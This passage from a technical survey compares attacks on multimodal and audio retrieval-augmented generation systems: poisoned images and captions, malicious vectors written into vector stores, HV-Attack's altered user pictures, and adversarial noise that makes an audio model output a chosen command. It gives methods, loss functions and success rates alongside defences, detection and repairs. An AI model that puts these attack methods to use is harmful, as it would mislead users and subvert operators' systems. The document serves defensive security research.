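The main obstacle to voting is finding enough independent evidence. The correct answer needs a lead of at least three votes to withstand one poisoned entry. Ha and colleagues' systems give the generator only one or two entries, so neither can reach that lead. A system that retrieves more entries still needs several photographs that each show the relevant detail, such as a café's door. In medical collections, the retrieved X-rays belong to different patients, so their diagnoses aren't votes on the same fact. Voting also needs one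 generator call per entry and can fail on questions that require combining two entries.

### Which defences could protect audio

None of these approaches is limited to pictures in principle, but most would need changes before they could protect a sound collection.

| Defence | What an audio version would need | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and recorded hashes | A hash of the recording and its caption | Text, with simulated signatures |
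| DSPrompt | Soft prompts trained for an audio encoder against altered sounds | Images with text |
| Querybank normalisation | Typical queries and their similarity to each sound | Natural hubs in video search, adversarial hubs in image search |
| Mutual Proximity | Distances between recordings | Altered songs in a music recommender |
| Separate answers and a vote | Several independent recordings that answer the question | Text |

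Mutual Proximity has the most direct test on audio, but the music recommender that Hoedt and colleagues defended with it had no generator.

Speech systems that search transcripts can use the text defences almost unchanged. They should count one vote per recording or uploader instead of one per transcript segment, because an attacker could repeat a false claim throughout an hour-long talk and fill all the results with its segments. Someone with several accounts could still cast several votes unless the operator checks who owns the accounts.

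## Attacks on the knowledge base compared with attacks on the generator

A tourist photographs the town hall, asks a multimodal RAG system for the building's name, and gets the answer "the railway station". An attacker could have caused this error by uploading a poisoned entry, by breaking into the vector store and changing the embeddings, or by altering the tourist's picture. Each attack requires different access and leaves different traces for the operator to find.

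| | Entry in the knowledge base | Stored vector | Generator's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | A file or caption that the operator accepts | The vector store, or a dataset of ready-made vectors | The picture or sound in someone's request |
| Gradients that help | The encoder's, for altered pixels or samples | None | The generator's, and the encoder's if the input is also the search query |
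| How long it lasts | Until someone deletes the entry | Until someone deletes or recomputes the vector | One request, or as long as a noise plays |
| Users it can reach | Everyone whose query retrieves the entry | Everyone whose query retrieves the entry | Those whose input the attacker can alter |
| What a log can show | The uploader and the answers that used the entry | A change with no matching upload | Genuine entries, and the altered input if the operator keeps it |

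### Writing directly into the vector store

An uploader can add only embeddings that the operator's encoder produces, but an intruder with write access can store any vector. An intruder who knows the question can store its embedding beside a false photograph. The similarity is then exactly 1, far above the usual score of a genuine photograph. The intruder needs a copy of the encoder to embed the question, but doesn't need to compute gradients.

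Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, studied an intruder who doesn't know the questions and puts malicious vectors at the centre of the stored ones. For $n$ points $x_i$ drawn at random with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and with $c$ for their average,

$$\mathbb{E}\|x_i-x_j\|^2=2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma),\qquad \mathbb{E}\|x_i-c\|^2=\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$$

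Here $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all dimensions. A typical point is therefore about 1.4 times as far from another point as from the centre. In high dimensions, nearly all distances are close to these averages, so the centre is often closer than any real neighbour. But in a very large collection, some neighbour may be closer by chance, so Li and colleagues split each collection into more than 3,000 clusters and used the centre of each.

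The paper's main tests used text collections. When malicious vectors equaled 1% of the collection, at least one reached the top ten for 46% to 95% of queries, depending on the benchmark, encoder and index type. One benchmark has about 9 million passages, so 1% is about 90,000 vectors, although the paper describes 1% as a small number. With a tenth as many malicious vectors, their share of the top ten on that benchmark fell from 54.9% to 15.2%.

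An intruder who can't read the stored vectors can encode public questions with the same encoder and aim malicious vectors at the centres of the question vectors. These malicious vectors took more than 30% of the top-ten places on 10 of 14 benchmarks. On six benchmarks, this method worked better than aiming at the stored vectors. It worked poorly on four, where questions and passages lie close together.

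The attack was weaker on two older collections of image vectors, where malicious vectors made up 18.1% and 11.0% of the top-ten results. Li and colleagues link this to these vectors having fewer dimensions and a different distribution. They did not test text questions against stored images. Aiming malicious vectors at public questions should work well in that case, because the modality gap usually keeps text and image vectors far apart. In ImageBind, a vector at the exact centre of the captions would also be closer to them than the altered photograph in the hub experiments was.

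The attack also made a text RAG system's answers worse overall. A score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, another question-answering benchmark. These drops don't show that an attacker can choose the system's answers.

### Finding a false vector

Operators can trace a poisoned upload with ordinary logs if these record who added each entry and which entries went into each answer. A changed vector is harder to trace. In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) compared vendors' documentation for seven widely used vector stores and found that most offer some record of access, but none checks by default whether a stored vector has changed since the operator added it.

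Wanger proposes a signature that covers the vector, its source and the encoder's name. It would expose later changes, but not a false vector that someone signed when it was added.

An operator can also re-encode a stored file and compare the result with the stored vector. The two should match, apart from small rounding differences, unless an intruder invented the stored vector. The operator has to know which encoder produced the stored vector. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing the model and version beside each vector, because changing the model invalidates earlier similarities without any warning. In Li and colleagues' tests, even two versions of one text encoder shared only 48% to 64% of their top-ten results.

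This check matters most for public datasets that come with ready-made vectors. Li and colleagues added malicious vectors to three of these datasets, and at least one malicious vector appeared in the top ten results for more than 93% of queries. An operator who loads such a dataset may never run the encoder on its contents, so the attacker needs no access to the operator's system.

### What repairs each kind of damage

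Most of the entries in this table follow from how the attacks work, since few researchers have tested repairs.

| Repair | Poisoned entry | False vector | Altered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the entry | Works | Works | Nothing to delete |
| Re-embed with the same encoder | No effect | Puts the entry back where its content belongs | No effect |
| Change the encoder and re-embed | Can defeat a pixel pattern, but not a visibly false picture | Puts the entry back where its content belongs | Can defeat a pattern aimed at the old encoder |
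| Retrain the generator | May make it repeat the false claim less often | May make it repeat the false claim less often | Can defeat a pattern aimed at the old generator |

Rebuilding the search index from the same vectors does not repair the damage, and the attack by Li and colleagues worked about equally well with four kinds of index. They accept that re-embedding works but call it too expensive to do often. Re-embedding 138 million passages took more than 10 hours on eight high-end processors, and they estimate that OpenAI's paid service would charge $166 or $1,079, depending on the model. That looks cheap for a single repair after a break-in, although images might cost more. Re-embedding leaves the false text or picture in the collection, so the operator still has to find and delete it.

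If an AI agent saves its answers in long-term memory, a false answer can remain there even after the entry that caused it is deleted. Xu and colleagues list three attacks that plant records in such memories to influence an agent's later plans and actions.

### HV-Attack: altering the user's picture

*HV-Attack* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) leaves the knowledge base unchanged and alters only the picture that a user sends with a question. It makes two versions of each picture, both within a perturbation budget of 8/255. The retriever receives one version, meant to make it return irrelevant entries, and the generator receives the other, meant to stop it from recognising what the picture shows.

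To make the retriever's version, the attacker uses the encoder's parameters and finds the database image least similar to the user's picture. In 50 steps, the attacker changes the pixels so that the picture fits that image's caption better than its own. Another 50 steps move it away from the user's question and towards a passage about the unrelated image. Both stages minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(|s_{\text{own}}-0.4\,s_{\text{other}}|+0.6,\ 0\big)$$

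where $s_{\text{own}}$ is the similarity to the original caption or question and $s_{\text{other}}$ is the similarity to the unrelated text. As printed, this loss is smallest when $s_{\text{own}}$ equals 0.4 times $s_{\text{other}}$, so the optimisation has no reason to push $s_{\text{own}}$ any lower.

The generator's version needs no access to the generator. Luo and colleagues used X-Transfer, a ready-made noise pattern designed to work on many models.

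The tests used 5,046 questions from OK-VQA, with 169,306 text passages as the knowledge base, and 1,000 questions from InfoSeek, with 2 million image-text pairs. Each cell gives the figures before and after the attack.

| Questions and retriever | Answer among the top five entries | BLIP-2 score | LLaVA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA, CLIP | 50.6%, 14.0% | 38.5%, 28.4% | – |
| OK-VQA, CLIP trained further for this task | 74.6%, 31.8% | 41.3%, 28.8% | – |
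| InfoSeek, SigLIP | 44.5%, 4.4% | 21.6%, 5.5% | 32.0%, 12.5% |
| InfoSeek, CLIP | 43.3%, 2.3% | 20.4%, 3.3% | 29.8%, 10.5% |

With the further-trained CLIP, slightly more than half of the drop in BLIP-2's score under HV-Attack came from worse retrieval. X-Transfer noise alone hardly affected retrieval and lowered the score from 41.3% to 35.5%. HV-Attack gives the generator the same noise but gives the retriever its own pattern, and it lowered the score to 28.8%.

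Using two versions of the picture is a serious weakness in the scenario. A real user uploads one file, which most systems presumably pass to both models. The attacker would have to intercept the picture inside the system to give each model a different version. Luo and colleagues report no test of one picture carrying both patterns.

Some researchers consider their attack on the generator a more severe threat than poisoning because it can go undetected. It would leave no false entry in the knowledge base, but the attacker has to alter a new picture for every question and can't choose which wrong answer the system gives. By comparison, a single poisoned entry, called an adversarial hub, ranked first for 21,136 captions.

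### Background noise and an audio language model

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* describes an attack that involves no retrieval. The researchers had access to the parameters of Qwen2-Audio, an open model that takes sound as input, and optimised two or four seconds of noise to make the model output a chosen sentence, such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". The model produced the exact sentence in all ten attempts in each of 12 settings. The input contained only the noise, so this test doesn't show that the noise would override someone speaking.

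The researchers also mixed noise with recorded speech to disrupt its transcription. They prepared the noise using 100 clips and tested it on 2,000. They counted an attempt as successful if the model was less certain of its output than it was for 99% of clean clips. Noise with a maximum amplitude of 0.1 succeeded 62.8% of the time, compared with 17.2% for random noise of similar strength.

Playing the noise aloud was harder. The researchers played it through a laptop speaker and recorded it on a phone. Noise optimised without simulated distortion never produced the target sentence. Noise optimised with simulated time shifts and missing frequency bands succeeded in seven of ten attempts, and in all ten when they also simulated background noise.

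Compressing the recording with EnCodec, a neural audio codec, stopped the attack every time. The noise had not been designed to withstand this compression, and the researchers expect that an attacker could adapt to it.

In an audio RAG system, noise that garbles a spoken question could affect both the search query and the question passed to the generator. It could affect everyone within earshot, but only while it plays. An operator who keeps transcripts but not recordings would see a strange question followed by retrieved entries that match it.

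### The poisoning cases side by side

This table gives one typical setting or a range for each attack. Access means access to models, and every attacker can also add entries.

| Attack | Query | Altered part | Access | Entries added | Retrieval success | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, image hub | Text | Image | Encoder's parameters | One for all queries | First for 85.1% | Not tested |
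| Zhang and colleagues, sound hub | Text | Sound | Encoder's parameters | One for all queries | First for 52.2% | Not tested |
| Ha and colleagues, LPA-Rt | Text | Image and caption | Retriever's parameters | One per question | 88.8% | Chosen answer for 56.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, dirty-label | Image and text | Text, beside a copy of the user's image | None to the retriever | Five per query | Included in final rate | Chosen answer for 98% |
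| Liu and colleagues, clean-label | Image and text | Image and text | Retriever's parameters | Five per query | Included in final rate | Chosen answer for 94% |
| Yang and colleagues, M3Att | Medical image | Image and report | Encoder's parameters or similarity scores | 40 for all queries | First for 32.6% | Performance down 8.78% on average |
| Liang and colleagues, Vis-Poison | Text | Image | None | One per question | First for 57.2–88.0% | Chosen answer for 40.2–65.4% |
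| Shereen and colleagues, targeted page | Text | Page image | Retriever's and generator's parameters | One per question | First for 40–100% | Not tested end to end |
| Edemacu and Shokri, MM-MEPA with CLIP | Text | Caption | An encoder to choose the caption | One per question | 40.4% | 40.1% with LLaVA, 50.0% with BLIP-2 |
| Wen and colleagues | Music request | Caption | None | Five per request | 98.0% of the top three | Similarity to target up from 0.28 to 0.48 |

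These rates don't show which attack is stronger. Xu and colleagues make the same point about text attacks, because studies assume attackers with different goals, budgets and access. Their examples include the 97% success rate in *PoisonedRAG*, with five passages for each known question, and another attack's score of 0.49 on a measure of how far it shifts opinions across questions the attacker doesn't know.

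Much of the difficulty in comparing these attacks comes from how "success" is defined. Luo and colleagues define it as the relative fall in a score, so a drop in recall from 43.3% to 2.3% is a success rate of 94.7%, and LLaVA's drop on OK-VQA from 63.3% to 54.2% is a success rate of 14.4%. If they instead counted how often the system gives the attacker's chosen answer, HV-Attack would have no success rate, because the attacker doesn't choose an answer.

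The attacks also faced different amounts of competition from genuine entries. A fair ranking would need the same collection, questions and number of entries for every attacker.

### Retrieval times steering

For an attack that aims at one false answer, the overall rate has a simple form:

$$P(\text{success})=r\,s+(1-r)\,b$$

Here $r$ is the chance that the poisoned entry reaches the generator, $s$ is the chance that the generator then gives the attacker's answer, and $b$ is the chance that it gives this answer without the entry. When $b$ is close to zero, the attack's success rate is about $r\,s$. *Vis-Poison* measured $r$ and $s$ separately, and their product was within one percentage point of the measured success rate.

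The term $b$ isn't always small. In the MM-MEPA row, BLIP-2's success rate of 50.0% exceeds the retrieval rate of 40.4%, so even with $s=1$, $b$ must be at least $(0.500-0.404)/0.596\approx0.16$. It is this high because the scoring is loose.

An operator who replaces only the generator changes $s$ but not $r$. This can help a great deal or hardly at all. Yang and colleagues gave five generators the same kind of poisoned chest X-ray cases. The generators' scores on yes/no questions from IU-XRay are below, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.

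| Generator | Clean retrieval | Poisoned case retrieved | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.6% | 66.5% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.9% | 87.4% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 89.6% | 61.5% | 28.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.2% | 20.5% | 32.7 |
| LLaVA-Med | 72.5% | 28.0% | 44.5 |

The comparison is rough because the queries that retrieve a poisoned case may be harder than average. Still, it is surprising that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost more than Gemini 2.5 Flash here, since in the earlier test of poisoned agent memories Claude followed only 6.0% of the retrieved images and Gemini followed 89.2%. A generator that resists one kind of poison may be easy to mislead with another.

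Even a generator with $s=0$ doesn't undo the attack completely, because the poisoned entry still takes up space in the context. If the system retrieves only one entry, the generator has no genuine evidence for a share $r$ of the queries.

Replacing only the retriever changes $r$, but how much depends on why the poisoned entry ranks high. Hubs transferred well only between closely related encoders, so a retriever of a different design should stop most of them. A dirty-label copy of the user's picture matches it perfectly in any encoder, so changing the encoder gives little protection. A new retriever may also change $s$, because it retrieves different entries alongside the poisoned one.

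Lowering the smaller factor reduces the attacker's overall success more than lowering the larger one by the same number of points. For LPA-Rt on WebQA, $r$ was 99.8% and $s$ was 23%. Lowering $r$ by 20 points would reduce overall success from 23% to about 18%, while lowering $s$ by 20 points would reduce it to about 3%.

### Where the distinction blurs

GPA-RtRrGen, the global attack by Ha and colleagues, enters through the knowledge base but uses the gradients of the retriever, reranker and generator together. Its success is a product of three factors:

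$$P(\text{shortlisted})\times P(\text{kept by the reranker}\mid\text{shortlisted})\times P(\text{steers the generator}\mid\text{kept})$$

If the operator replaces the generator, the image may no longer affect the last factor but may still crowd out genuine entries. Deleting the image ends all three effects. The image is therefore a knowledge-base attack in terms of access, duration and repair, although the attacker designs it partly to attack the generator. HV-Attack is the reverse case, since it arrives in the user's input but does about half its damage through retrieval.

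An altered input can also become a poisoned entry. If a site indexes the pictures users send with their questions, a picture altered to disrupt one request stays in the collection and can be retrieved for later ones.

Some attackers compromise the retriever itself. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes manipulated encoders that send whole classes of queries to the wrong entries even when the index is clean. Deleting entries or re-embedding them with the same encoder doesn't help, so the operator has to replace the encoder.

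Xu and colleagues handle mixed cases by sorting attacks by where the attacker first acts. Only five of their 64 attack papers describe attacks that begin with the query, the ranking or the retriever, far fewer than describe attacks that begin with content entering the collection. The rule is sensible for an operator because the point of entry largely determines what to remove.

### Evidence from deployed systems

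All the attacks in the table of cases ran on research collections. The closest to a live system was the Pinecone tutorial application, which Zhang and colleagues filled with benchmark photographs. Prinz and colleagues manipulated a real music recommender, but it had no generator.

None of these studies documents an attacker poisoning an image or audio RAG system in public use. This is weak evidence about how often it happens, because the researchers set out to build attacks, not collect incidents. An incident would also be easy to miss, since a wrong answer based on a poisoned photograph looks much like an ordinary retrieval error.

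To tell an attack on the knowledge base from an attack on the generator, an operator would need to keep the user's input, the retrieved entries with their scores, the encoder's version and the answer. The operator could then rerun the request without the suspect entry. If the false answer disappears, the entry probably caused it, and the upload record may show whether someone planted the entry or made an honest mistake.
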